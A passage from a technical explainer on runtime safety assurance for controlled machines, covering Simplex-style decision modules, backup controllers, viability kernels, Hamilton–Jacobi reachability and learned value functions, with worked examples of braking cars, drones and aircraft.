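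**The disturbances.** In the scalar example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.2, take B = R = [−4, 4] and suppose the decision module predicts the next state with w = 0. At x = 3.5 the advanced controller proposes u = −0.2. The predicted next state is exactly 4, so the module accepts. If w turns out to be 0.2, the state is 4.2, which lies outside R, and a steady disturbance can then push it out of A despite the backup's maximum control. The same error would be harmless in the middle of R, so a test that rarely visits the edge could easily miss it. (The premise also assumes that W has a bound. Random disturbances without one call for a different kind of guarantee.)

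The induction argument requires the backup set B to be invariant, meaning that the backup policy keeps the system in B once it gets there. Suppose a drone's backup policy is to stop and hover, and B contains every hovering state away from obstacles. Each check passes as long as the drone can come to a hover in time. But hovering drains the battery, so if the backup stays in control for long enough, the drone crashes even though it reached B as planned. B is not invariant once the state includes the battery charge. A backup that lands the drone while enough charge remains would fix this.

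*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as a set of admissible states from which the baseline controller keeps all future states in the same set. This definition includes the premise, but one must still prove that a given set satisfies it.

**Motion between decisions.** A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 10 m in half a second. If there is a wall 20 cm thick halfway along that stretch, with open air behind it, the predicted state at the end of the period is still in R, because the drone could stop and hover from there. A check that tests only this final state accepts the action, and the drone flies into the wall. The naive check on the car in the first section had the opposite fault, because it tested for collisions during the next half second but not whether the car could still stop afterwards.

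A discrete-time proof that B is invariant covers only the states at decision times, so the designer must also show that the backup keeps the system in A between those times.

**The takeover.** The car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with a margin of zero, and the decision module correctly rejects a proposal to coast. If the brakes come on a tenth of a second late, the car rolls 2 m before it starts braking, and that delay alone causes it to hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

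One remedy is to build the delay into the check. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots in which the two controllers and the decision module run as separate periodic processes. The decision module runs every Δ seconds, and after it switches, up to another Δ seconds may pass before the safe controller first runs. The module therefore leaves the advanced controller in charge only if the system would remain in the safe set for the next 2Δ seconds under *any* sequence of actions.

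This somewhat restricts the advanced controller. Let Δ be half a second and let the car's greatest acceleration be 2 m/s². A car that starts at 20 m/s and accelerates at that rate for one second covers 21 m and reaches 22 m/s, from which it needs 48.4 m to stop. The module would therefore switch at any distance below 69.4 m, even if the advanced controller proposed coasting. The check that uses the proposed action and assumes an immediate takeover allows coasting down to 50 m.

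The **model** premise fails if, for example, a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², so that it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The decision module still assumes 5 m/s² and lets the car come within 40 m of the wall before braking. The car then hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s, even though all the software behaves as its designers proved it would. This is the only one of the six premises that mathematics cannot settle, because it concerns the road and the brakes.

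### What the theorem does not assume

The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if that controller is badly trained, broken or hostile. Desai and colleagues need to know only the set of actions the controller could output, because their module considers all of them. A module that sees each proposed action before it takes effect does not need to know even that set. Damare and colleagues tested this by attacking the neural controller of a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, and the system stayed safe.

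However, the controller must have no influence except through its proposals. A program that shares a processor with the decision module might use so much computing time that the backup takes over late. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume reliable hardware, since the Simplex architecture is not meant to tolerate hardware failures.

In the scheme proved above, the advanced controller regains control after a rejection as soon as one of its proposals passes, as it did at 2 s in the car's run. Bastani gives the example of a running robot whose recovery policy has begun to slow it down. The learned policy can resume before the robot stops.

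Some designs use a separate rule for returning control. In SOTER, the advanced controller may take over again when the state lies in a smaller, "safer" set, from which no sequence of actions can leave the safe set within 2Δ. Desai and colleagues also require the safe controller to eventually bring the state into this smaller set, so that the advanced controller can regain control. Their safety theorem does not use this requirement.

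Damare and colleagues choose their return rule by a heuristic because they say the choice does not affect safety. This is true only if the first action after the return also passes the ordinary check, and their decision logic as written does not check that action. The heuristic compares the value of a barrier function with its current rate of change, and also requires the state to be some distance from the admissible limits. For the car, the margin can serve as the barrier function. Its rate of change is zero during full braking, so any positive margin satisfies the comparison. In the run above, one more period of braking would bring the car to 36.25 m at 19 m/s, with its margin still at 15 cm. If the rule returned control then, half a second of unchecked acceleration would leave the car 13.5 m short of the distance it needs to stop. Applying the ordinary check to that first action fixes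 the problem.

Frequent switching may wear out the machinery or make the ride uncomfortable, but it does not invalidate the theorem, because at least one control period separates any two switches. A supervisor that watches the state continuously has no such built-in gap. Infinitely many switches could occur in a finite time, and a proof that follows the system from switch to switch would not cover what happens afterwards. Wintz and Sanfelice, in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, construct an example in which the time between switches shrinks towards zero. They prove that their system stays in the safe set for as long as its solution exists, then add conditions under which the solution exists forever. Guaranteeing a minimum time between switches requires a further condition on the distance between the two switching regions.

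If the decision module does not finish a check in time, it treats the proposal as rejected and the backup takes over. This is harmless because the current state is already known to be in R, either because the previous check established it or because the backup was in control and kept it there. Bastani suggests such a time limit for this reason. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the black-box version of Simplex similarly falls back on a stored safe profile when its check runs out of time.

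The time limit must expire by the moment of decision. A module that keeps the old action running while it finishes its calculation delays the takeover, and a delay of a tenth of a second was enough to crash the car. If every check times out, the backup stays in control, so a slow processor reduces performance but not safety.

### What "one-step" leaves out

The phrase "one-step check" suggests that half a second of prediction buys an eternity of safety. The decision module does predict the advanced controller's effect for only half a second. But when it accepts a proposal to coast at 50 m and 20 m/s, it relies on three separate claims:

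| Claim | Time covered |
|---|---|
| Coasting leaves the car 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s | the next 0.5 s |
| Full braking from there stops the car short of the wall | the following 4 s |
| A stopped car with its brakes on stays where it is | all time after that |

The guarantee has no time limit because of the last line, which was proved before the car moved. Each acceptance establishes a new recovery from the next state. Each rejection uses up one period of the existing recovery, and if the rejections continue, the system reaches B.

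A faulty invariance proof can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, because the system does not need B while the decision module keeps accepting proposals. The drone with the hovering backup might fly for months with only occasional, brief interventions before the backup has to stay in control until the battery runs out.

Designers can divide the work between design time and run time in different ways. Bastani's module simulates the recovery at every check and stops when the simulated state enters B. Yang and colleagues compute a barrier certificate in advance that covers the recovery and everything after it, so their module predicts only one period. They define recoverability over unlimited time because it is generally unknown how long a backup will need to overcome a system's momentum. One-period checks need little computation at run time, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of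 Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes that their guarantees depend on the quality of the certificates, and that a restrictive certificate makes the check conservative.

### The same argument in program verification

Computer scientists prove facts about loops in much the same way. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass preserves, so it is true after any number of passes. If the invariant implies the property the programmer wants, the loop never violates that property.

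The comparison is more than an analogy, because a controlled machine can be written as a loop. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) describe a car this way in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*. The controller picks an acceleration, the car moves for at most ε seconds, and the loop repeats any number of times. KeYmaera is a theorem prover for such programs. Its language can leave a choice open, so one proof covers every controller that might make that choice. This is how the model represents an untrusted controller.

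In the simplest cases, the wanted property is itself a loop invariant. Mitsch gives an example in *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, where the property is that a car's speed is never negative. Usually the property is too weak to be an invariant. "The car has not hit the wall" holds after every pass of a well-supervised loop, but a single pass can break it from some states where it holds. The prover needs the stronger statement d ≥ v²/10. Programmers call this strengthening the invariant, and it is the same step as going from A to R.

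In *European Train Control System*, Platzer and Quesel give a proof of this kind for trains. Each train receives permission to travel up to a certain point. Its speed controller may pick any acceleration within limits that depend on the recommended speed, but a protection unit overrides it with full braking once the remaining distance falls to a threshold. Their first model followed the official specification and was unsafe because the specification did not state how large the threshold had to be. Platzer and Quesel derived a condition on the threshold that is necessary and sufficient for safety when up to ε seconds may pass between decisions. They then verified the system almost fully automatically, including a version with disturbances.

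Their protection unit does not take into account the acceleration the speed controller has chosen, so the threshold must allow for the worst choice. At 20 m/s, the car would have to brake at 54.35 m whatever the controller chose. The decision module in the Simplex version evaluates the chosen acceleration, so it can let the car coast for longer.

An ordinary program proof must show in advance that every pass through the loop preserves the invariant. The Simplex loop can't be proved this way because it contains a controller that nobody can analyse. The decision module instead tests each pass just before it happens and, if the test fails, substitutes the backup controller, which has already been proved to preserve the invariant.

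The method also applies to safety properties other than collision avoidance. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues point out that any safety property becomes an invariant if suitable variables are added to the state. One example is a ground rover that must never run out of power. Its navigation system guarantees that driving back to the last power station takes no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving it. If the state includes the energy spent since that station, the rover can recover from any state in which its remaining charge is at least that amount.

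## Viability kernels and the limit on what a fallback can certify

The car's recoverable set depends on how hard its backup brakes. Full braking at 5 m/s² stops the car from 20 m/s in 40 m. A designer concerned about the passengers might choose a backup that brakes at only 2.5 m/s², which needs 400/5 = 80 m. The decision module would then let the car coast at 20 m/s only until it is 90 m from the wall, compared with 50 m for a full-braking backup. Between 40 m and 80 m from the wall, the car is outside the gentler backup's recoverable set, although full braking would still stop it in time.

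Below 40 m, no backup can help. The car cannot slow down faster than 5 m/s², so it hits the wall under any policy.

The *viability kernel*, V, is the set of states from which at least one policy can keep the system in A forever, whatever disturbances from W occur. It depends on the physics, the actuators, the disturbances and the safety rules, but not on the backup. For the car, V is the set of states with d ≥ v²/10. If the horizon is long enough, full braking recovers every state in V, so R = V. The gentle backup recovers only the states with d ≥ v²/5.

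The term comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. The theory is also used outside engineering. For example, *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) applies it to managing ecosystems.

### Why there is a largest invariant set

Suppose two controlled-invariant sets, S₁ and S₂, lie in A. From any state in S₁, some action keeps the system in S₁, and therefore in the union S₁ ∪ S₂. The same holds for S₂, so the union is controlled invariant. The argument works for any number of sets, even infinitely many. The union of all controlled-invariant subsets of A is therefore itself controlled invariant, and it contains all the others.

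This largest set is V. Every state in it belongs to V, because some policy can keep the system in the set, and so in A, forever. Conversely, from any state in V, some policy keeps the system in A forever. After one period, the rest of that policy still keeps the system in A, so the new state is also in V. V is therefore controlled invariant, which makes it one of the sets in the union.

The intersection of two controlled invariant sets need not be controlled invariant. Suppose the system must move from state a to either b or c, and can then stay there. The sets {a, b} and {a, c} are both controlled invariant, but their intersection {a} is not.

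By the union argument, a designer can also combine two backup policies, say one that swerves left and one that swerves right. The decision module can then accept any action after which at least one of them is sure to work, as long as it records which one.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, proved the discrete-time result for systems with disturbances almost twenty years before Aubin's book. He called a set "strongly reachable" if some control law can keep the system in the set forever from every starting state in it, a property also called controlled invariance. He showed that if a controller can hold the system in a region forever from at least one starting state, the region contains a largest strongly reachable set. He also showed that a fixed control law can keep the system in the region from every starting state where a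 time-varying one can.

None of this requires the sets to have a particular shape. Continuous-time theory usually uses closed sets because Nagumo's condition applies to them. According to *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach*, the kernel for a system without a control input is the largest closed subset of A in which the system can remain, provided that A is closed and the velocity is continuous in the state and grows at most linearly with it. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) also includes closedness in its discrete-time definition.

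### The most permissive check

The recoverable set R of any backup, however sophisticated, lies within V. The backup keeps the system in R, and R lies in A, so R is one of the controlled-invariant sets that make up V.

No safety mechanism of any kind can guarantee that the system stays in A if it starts outside V, because for every policy some sequence of disturbances in W eventually drives the system out of A. The advanced controller, decision module and backup together form a policy, so the same limit applies to them, and any rule that lets the system leave V loses the guarantee.

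The system can leave V and still avoid an accident if the disturbances are favorable. In the scalar example x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2, V is [−4, 4]. If the state reaches 4.1 and the next disturbance is zero, the backup brings it to 3.92, back inside V.

The most permissive correct check therefore accepts an action exactly when, for every disturbance in W, the system stays in A during the control period and ends it in V. The induction argument works with V in place of R, provided that the installed backup can keep the system in V. (V here counts only policies that choose once per control period. A controller that could also react between decisions might save slightly more states.)

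*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calls the acceptable actions at a state its viable controls. In the scalar example, an action u is viable at x if |1.2x + u| ≤ 3.8, which leaves room for a disturbance of 0.2:

| State | Viable actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | all, from −1 to 1 |
| 3 | from −1 to 0.2 |
| 4 | only −1 |

In the middle of V the advanced controller may do as it likes, and at the edge it has no choice at all.

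Mehmood and colleagues distinguish in a similar way between a "correct" decision module, which accepts only permanently safe plans, and an "optimal" one, which accepts all of them. A correct module may reject everything. Their plans, however, are fixed lists of commands with the last one repeated forever, and this can be far more restrictive than V. In the scalar example, no such list is safe from any state. The system amplifies each disturbance by 20 percent per period, so after fourteen periods the state could be anywhere in a band 23.7 wide, while A is only 20 wide. The backup policy succeeds because it responds to each disturbance as it arrives. (Mehmood and colleagues mention that more general kinds of plan are possible.)

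*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of the switching rule. In continuous time, the fallback takes over when the current state reaches the edge of V. In discrete time, the rule tests the state that the proposed action would produce. Using the continuous-time rule with half-second decisions would be a mistake, because it would let the car coast at 45 m and 20 m/s, where it is still inside V but would be outside V by the next decision.

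### Shrinking the admissible set

The definition of V offers no way to compute it, since nobody can try every policy. The standard algorithm starts with A and repeatedly removes states from which no action is sure to keep the system in what remains. Let A₀ = A, and let Aₙ₊₁ be the set of states x in Aₙ such that

there is a u in U with f(x, u, w) ∈ Aₙ for every w in W.

Aₙ then contains the states from which some policy can keep the system in A for n periods. The algorithm never removes a state in V, because some action from that state keeps the system in V. If a round removes nothing, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the remaining set, so that set is controlled invariant and equals V.

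In the scalar example, a state survives a round if its worst next state under the best action lies within the current half-width. This leads to the same rule as for the recoverable sets:

new half-width = (old half-width + 0.8)/1.2.

Here, however, it starts from 10 instead of 1, and gives 4 + 6/1.2ⁿ after n rounds.

| n | Half-width of Aₙ | Half-width of R with horizon n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
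| 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8.17 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 7.47 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 4.97 | 3.52 |
| 20 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Both columns approach 4 without reaching it. The algorithm eventually removes every state outside [−4, 4], and the backup policy can keep the system in that interval, so V is exactly [−4, 4]. No other policy could keep the system in a larger set.

An engineer who stops the calculation early can safely use any recoverable set in the table, because the backup keeps the system in it, but can't safely use any of the outer sets. For example, x = 5 belongs to A₉, whose half-width is 5.16, but a steady disturbance of 0.2 drives the system from there out of A on the tenth step despite maximum control. A check that looks nine steps ahead for a safe path therefore approves x = 5, even though the worst disturbance forces a violation from there.

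Looking further ahead moves the problem closer to the edge of V but does not remove it. From 4.01, for example, the system can last 35 steps, but it fails on the 36th. A decision module that used one of the outer sets in place of R would eventually have to reject a proposal without a working backup to replace it.

Engineers can also find inner sets without simulating a backup. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* notes that any controlled-invariant set in A approximates V from the inside. For linear systems that feedback can stabilise, Bertsekas gives a recursion that yields an invariant ellipsoid and a matching linear control law, provided the actuators are strong enough.

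*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) runs the shrinking algorithm on pairs of states and actions. The algorithm deletes every pair that leads out of the current set of states, then every state with no pairs left, and repeats until nothing changes. The surviving pairs give the most permissive check as a table of acceptable actions for each state.

### When the limit is not the kernel

Running the algorithm forever does not always produce V. In one counterexample, the controller must begin by setting a timer to any whole number of periods, and the machine fails when the timer runs out. The algorithm never removes the starting state, because for every round n the controller could have chosen a number larger than n. But the machine eventually fails whichever number the controller picks, so V is empty.

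Bertsekas constructs examples with the same defect. He interprets the limit set as the states from which a controller can survive any number of steps fixed in advance, using a policy that may depend on that number. In the timer example, the controller can survive for a thousand periods or a million, but the number must be fixed before it sets the timer.

Bertsekas proves that the shrinking sets converge to V if, from some round onwards, the acceptable state-action pairs form a non-empty compact set (in ordinary Euclidean space, one that is closed and bounded). The timer fails this condition because it has no largest setting. The scalar example satisfies the condition, as do many systems in which A and U are closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous and the disturbance is additive. The algorithm finishes in finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states and actions, which he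 notes is the case in any solution by digital computer.

A computer's finite problem only approximates the real one, however, because the next state usually falls between grid points and the algorithm has to round it. Published descriptions differ on the direction of the resulting error. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), Saint-Pierre's viability algorithm approximates V from outside, so at any finite resolution the result generally includes some states outside V. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* describes the grid result as an inner approximation, under technical assumptions. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that the result may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and may label unsafe states as safe.

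A designer should therefore have a proof for the version in use. One cautious algorithm divides the states into cells and keeps a cell only if some action takes every state in it to a surviving cell, whatever the disturbance. When the algorithm stops, the surviving cells form a controlled-invariant set, even if the grid is coarse. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* presents a method whose errors are also conservative at every resolution.

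### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the same calculation but gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(x) be the margin by which x satisfies the safety rules, negative if it breaks them. The *value* J(x) is the smallest margin the system will have from x onwards if the controller acts to maximize it and the disturbance acts to minimize it. V is the set of states where J(x) ≥ 0.

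In discrete time, the value satisfies

J(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of J(f(x, u, w)) }.

One solves this by starting with J = ℓ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After n rounds, the states with a value of zero or more are exactly those in Aₙ. In the scalar example, with ℓ(x) = 10 − |x|, the value at x = 5 starts at 5, falls to 4.8 and then 4.56, and is still 0.84 after nine rounds but −0.19 after ten. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes the same problem with its own algorithm, which guarantees nothing until it converges because a state that looks safe in one round may turn unsafe in a later one.

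The equation also has wrong solutions. If the margins are bounded below, any constant below that bound satisfies the equation but labels every state unsafe. The right solution is the largest one, just as V is the largest controlled-invariant set. Iterating downwards from ℓ converges to it under conditions like those Bertsekas requires.

In continuous time, let J(x, t) be the smallest margin over the next t seconds. It satisfies

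min{ −∂J/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − J } = 0, with J(x, 0) = ℓ(x),

where H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise J against the worst disturbance. Either the most dangerous moment is the present one, so that J = ℓ, or it lies ahead, and J changes with the horizon at the rate H. The action that achieves this rate is the safest one available, so solving the equation also produces a backup policy. For the car in V, full braking is such an action.

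Grid methods solve this equation well, but only for small systems. Wang and colleagues computed the kernel for a model car on a race track with five state variables (two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate). Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. One more variable with 50 grid values would raise that to about 8 billion, and a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. They put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware, unless the system's structure lets engineers split the problem up.

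Within that limit, the kernel is a good standard for judging backups. Kim and colleagues computed it for a vehicle with four state variables and plotted it alongside the sets that three backup-based methods recover.

### Learned value functions

For larger systems, researchers replace the grid with a neural network that maps a state and a time to a value. DeepReach, the best-known such method, trains the network until it approximately satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen points. By late 2026, learned methods could handle much larger systems than grids can. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions and applies its method to small racing cars with more than 16,000 sensor inputs.

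Training these networks with methods like DeepReach is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, according to *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning is an alternative, but its repeated updates are guaranteed to converge to a single answer only if a discount factor gives later dangers less weight, and this changes the answer. *Contract2Reach* avoids discounting by dividing the horizon into time slices and solving them from last to first, with an approximation that gives each slice a single solution. The paper tests the method on a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a system with 40. It proves that the exact scheme converges to the true value function as the steps shrink, but the network only approximates that scheme.

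For a safety check, the direction of the network's errors matters more than their average size. A learned value that is too low makes the decision module reject some safe actions, while one that is too high may let the system leave V. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared two standard methods with exact solutions for a pair of aircraft, one trying to collide with the other. The learned value was too high at roughly half of all states. Most of those states were too far from the boundary for the error to matter, but the methods still labelled 0.2 to 2.7 percent of the unsafe states as safe.

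Givens and colleagues trained a network to stay slightly below the true value, which cut this error to less than 0.1 percent. An exact solution to their modified equation would never classify an unsafe state as safe. The trained network violates the required inequality at 1 to 3 percent of sampled points, and the effect shows in simulation. In the six-variable version of the problem, every test flight began in a state that the exact solution had confirmed as safe. Against an adversary trained to attack, 16 percent of flights ended in a collision without a safety filter, and 7.8 percent did with the new method. An exact value function should have prevented nearly all of these collisions.

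Their test problems also have a horizon of one time unit. Unless the value has stopped changing by then, even an exact solution describes the states that can avoid a collision for that long, which is an outer set like Aₙ. (In Wang and colleagues' race-track example, the value took five seconds to settle.)

Wang and colleagues evaluated several methods on the race track against their grid solution. A DeepReach-family network had a false-safe rate of 0.00 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 0.21 percent. A hand-derived certificate that ignores actuator limits had a false-safe rate of 25.51 percent. The recoverable set of a backup that slows down and turns away from the track's edge had a false-safe rate of 2.35 percent. A true recoverable set cannot extend beyond V, so either the backup set was not quite invariant, or the calculation of R or the grid solution contained small errors.

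Such grading is impossible when the system is too large for a grid. For a seven-variable race car, Wang and colleagues instead ran two-second simulations from a million random states. After adjusting the sets to fit the results, they could state with near certainty that at most 1 percent of each certified set was unsafe. This is useful evidence about typical states, but an advanced controller does not visit states at random, and a hostile one would steer toward the unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can miss the worst case, and they judge that methods for verifying learned certificates lag well behind methods for producing them.

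A designer can still use a learned solution without trusting its values, because training also produces a policy for steering away from danger, which can serve as Bastani's trained recovery policy. The decision module still checks that the recovery reaches B, so an error in the learned value cannot make the module accept a state outside V.

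## How the check is carried out while the system runs

The decision module often has a tenth of a second or less to decide whether an action keeps the system in A and ends the period in R, and it rarely has a list of the states in R to consult. Engineers have four main ways to make this decision. They divide the work differently between design time and run time, and the fact that the induction carries forward can vary between them, so they also differ in which parts must be correct.

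### Testing against a precomputed set

Sometimes the designer can compute R, or at least a certified part of it, in advance. In that case, the module predicts the system's state at the end of the period and tests whether it is in the computed set. As in the general proof, the fact carried from one decision to the next is that the state is in R.

The barrier-based Simplex design of Damare and colleagues does this without simulating anything. The designer first finds a barrier certificate h that is positive only at states from which the backup policy keeps the system safe. (The sign is the reverse of the one used for the water tank, but it matches the car's margin.) While the system runs, the module needs to know whether h will still be positive after one control period η of the proposed action u. A Taylor expansion predicts this from the present state:

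ĥ(x, u) = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

Here h′, h″ and so on are the successive time derivatives of h under the action u. The designer works out their formulas from the model in advance, so the module only has to put in the numbers.

The prediction is slightly wrong because it stops after n terms. By Taylor's theorem, the error equals the next derivative at some unknown moment in the period, multiplied by ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!. Damare and colleagues therefore define λ(u) as the largest size this error could have anywhere in A. The module switches to the backup if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0.

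For the car, h = d − v²/10, which gives h′ = −v(1 + u/5) and h″ = −u(1 + u/5). With n = 1, a speed of 20 m/s and a period of half a second, the numbers are:

| Proposed action | Predicted loss of margin | Error bound λ | Loss the module allows for | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 14 m | 0.35 m | 14.35 m | 14.35 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 6 m | 0.15 m | 6.15 m | 5.85 m |

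The module requires 30 cm more than gentle braking needs, because λ doesn't give the error's direction and the module has to allow for an error in the unsafe direction. With n = 2, the prediction would be exact for this car.

The bound λ is valid only while the state stays in A, because the designer searched for the largest error only there. The module therefore also checks that the state will stay in A for the next period. Damare and colleagues describe A by an upper and a lower limit on each state variable. They calculate the most each variable could change in one period from any admissible state, and move the limits inwards by that amount. If the current state lies outside this smaller set, the module switches to the backup regardless of ĥ.

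This condition takes little computation to test, but it can be more restrictive than necessary. Suppose the car's top speed is 30 m/s. At that speed it covers 15 m in half a second, so the module brakes the car whenever it comes within 15 m of the wall, even if it is moving at 1 m/s and could stop in 10 cm. The condition is much less restrictive in a system whose variables barely change during one period.

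The published proof mistakenly treats ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout the period. The formula predicts h only at the end of the period, so h could fall below zero and recover before then. The result still holds if the limits on the variables are the only safety rules, because the second condition keeps the state within those limits during the period and h has to be positive only when the period ends. If some states inside the limits are also unsafe, the module would have to bound h at every moment up to η.

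The method works with a certificate from any source. Damare and colleagues also implemented a tool that trains a small neural network to serve as h, then uses an optimiser to search for violations that guide further training. But such a network is made of flat pieces, and its derivatives jump where the pieces meet. The Taylor bound assumes that the derivatives don't jump, so a smooth polynomial certificate is safer here.

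### Simulating the recovery

A precomputed set has to cover every situation the system might meet. Bastani considers a car that must drive among walls, buildings and trees whose positions nobody knows in advance. Putting those positions into the state makes the set far too large to compute. His alternative, model predictive shielding, examines only the one state that the proposed action would lead to:

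1. Predict the state at the end of the period under the proposed action.
2. If this state is in B, accept the action.
3. If it breaks a safety rule, reject the action.
4. Otherwise, simulate one more period under the backup policy and go back to step 2 with the new state.

If N states in a row pass through the loop without one of them being in B, the module rejects the action.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the advanced controller proposes to coast. The first predicted state is 40 m from the wall. Under simulated braking, the distance then falls to 30.6, 22.5, 15.6, 10, 5.6, 2.5, 0.6 and 0 m, where the car has stopped. The stopped state is the ninth tested, so N must be at least 9. With N = 8, the module would reject a recoverable action.

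The only proof needed beforehand is that the backup policy keeps the system in B. The induction still carries membership in R from one step to the next, but the module establishes it for a single state instead of looking it up. The computation needed for a check grows in proportion to N. For his cart-pole system, Bastani had to certify a region around the upright position at only one place on the track. The physics is the same everywhere along the track, so he could shift the region to wherever the cart was.

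The cart experiment used two neural networks, one for driving and one for recovery. Each had one hidden layer of 200 units, and both trained on runs of 200 steps. Over 100 random runs of that length, the learned driving policy kept the pole within its limit every time without the shield, so adding the shield only slowed it down.

Bastani then let the same networks control the cart for 1,000 steps. The learned policy still travelled well, but its safety score fell to almost zero. The shielded policy kept a perfect score. (Bastani defines the score as the chance that a randomly chosen state from a run is safe. If the first 200 steps were as safe as before, the learned policy should have scored at least 20 percent, so the figure probably counts whole runs.)

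The recovery network had also trained only on short runs, but a poor recovery policy reduces performance but not safety. The cart was simulated, though, so the module's predictions were as accurate as predictions can be. The experiment is good evidence that the switching logic works with a policy running outside the conditions it was trained in, but it does not test the model.

Predictive safety filters are closely related to the model predictive safety certification that Bastani describes. At each decision, an optimiser searches for a new recovery plan, and every plan must end in an invariant set.

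### Storing a verified plan

After each check, Bastani's module discards the recovery it has simulated and trusts the backup policy to reproduce it if necessary. The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues keeps the recovery in memory instead. Each period goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. A backup generator writes a plan, a list of commands that begins with the proposed one.
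3. The decision module checks whether the plan would keep the system safe forever, with the last command repeated indefinitely. If so, the plan replaces the one in memory. If not, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

The induction now carries forward a different fact, that memory holds a plan which is permanently safe from the current state. If the module has just accepted a new plan, its check has established this. If it has kept the old one, the remaining commands are still safe, because the machine is where the plan said it would be. (With disturbances, it is in one of the states that the check allowed for.)

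Neither case depends on where the plan came from, so the backup generator does not have to be correct either. If it always produced nonsense, the machine would finish the old plan and then keep repeating its last command. The designer must still supply an initial safe plan. For robots at rest, this is to stay put, and for a group of aircraft, it was to circle clockwise forever.

The module must also establish that the aircraft stay safe after the last command. Mehmood and colleagues do this with geometry, where other designs use the invariant set B. Each plan must end with every aircraft nearly level and every pair having moved apart for several seconds. This test is sound if the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, because the squared distance between two such aircraft is a quadratic function of time that curves upwards. Once that distance is rising, it never falls.

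The corresponding test for a group of ground robots is not sound, because it requires only that the straight paths ahead of the robots do not cross. Two robots heading towards each other on parallel tracks one unit apart would pass this test, even though the required separation was 1.7. The problem did not show up in simulation, where twelve robots changed places across a circle and never came closer than 1.724 to each other, although the module fell back on its stored plan ten times. But the safety theorem assumes a correct check, which the test used for the aircraft would have provided.

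In the aircraft simulations, the advanced controller sent F-16s straight across a circle so that they would all meet in the middle. The backup generator used neural networks compressed from the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that earlier analysis had mostly tested with two aircraft at a time. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them came within 175 ft of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required minimum separation of 1,500 ft, the smallest separation was 1,602 ft. Fifteen aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed and stayed at least 1,500.5 ft apart.

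A module that intervenes only when it must will often run close to its limit, so a margin of half a foot is not in itself alarming. The designer therefore has to set a limit that already includes all the separation the aircraft need. Here the limit was 1,500 ft, three times the 500 ft that counts as a near collision.

Another design, gatekeeper, also keeps a verified plan in memory, but its plans can begin with many periods of the advanced controller's behaviour instead of one. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, assume that a planner supplies a nominal trajectory for the next several seconds. The software builds candidate trajectories that follow the nominal one until some switching time and then follow a backup trajectory into B. It simulates each candidate only until the candidate reaches B. It then commits to the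 best valid candidate, or keeps its current committed trajectory if none is valid.

The search is fast because only one number, the switching time, varies. In a simulated formation flight around obstacles and weapons zones, Agrawal and Panagou found nearly optimal trajectories in 1 percent of the time that a general-purpose optimiser took. They can also bound how far a candidate trajectory is from optimal. The candidate follows the nominal trajectory until the switch, so it is penalised for deviating only after that, and a better trajectory could remove at most that penalty.

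Switching to the backup later can be valid even when switching earlier is not. Suppose a car may drive over a level crossing but must never stop on it. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, the crossing lies between 45 m and 55 m ahead, and the backup is full braking.

| Coast for | Car stops after | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | before the crossing |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | on the crossing |
| 1 s | 60 m | beyond the crossing |

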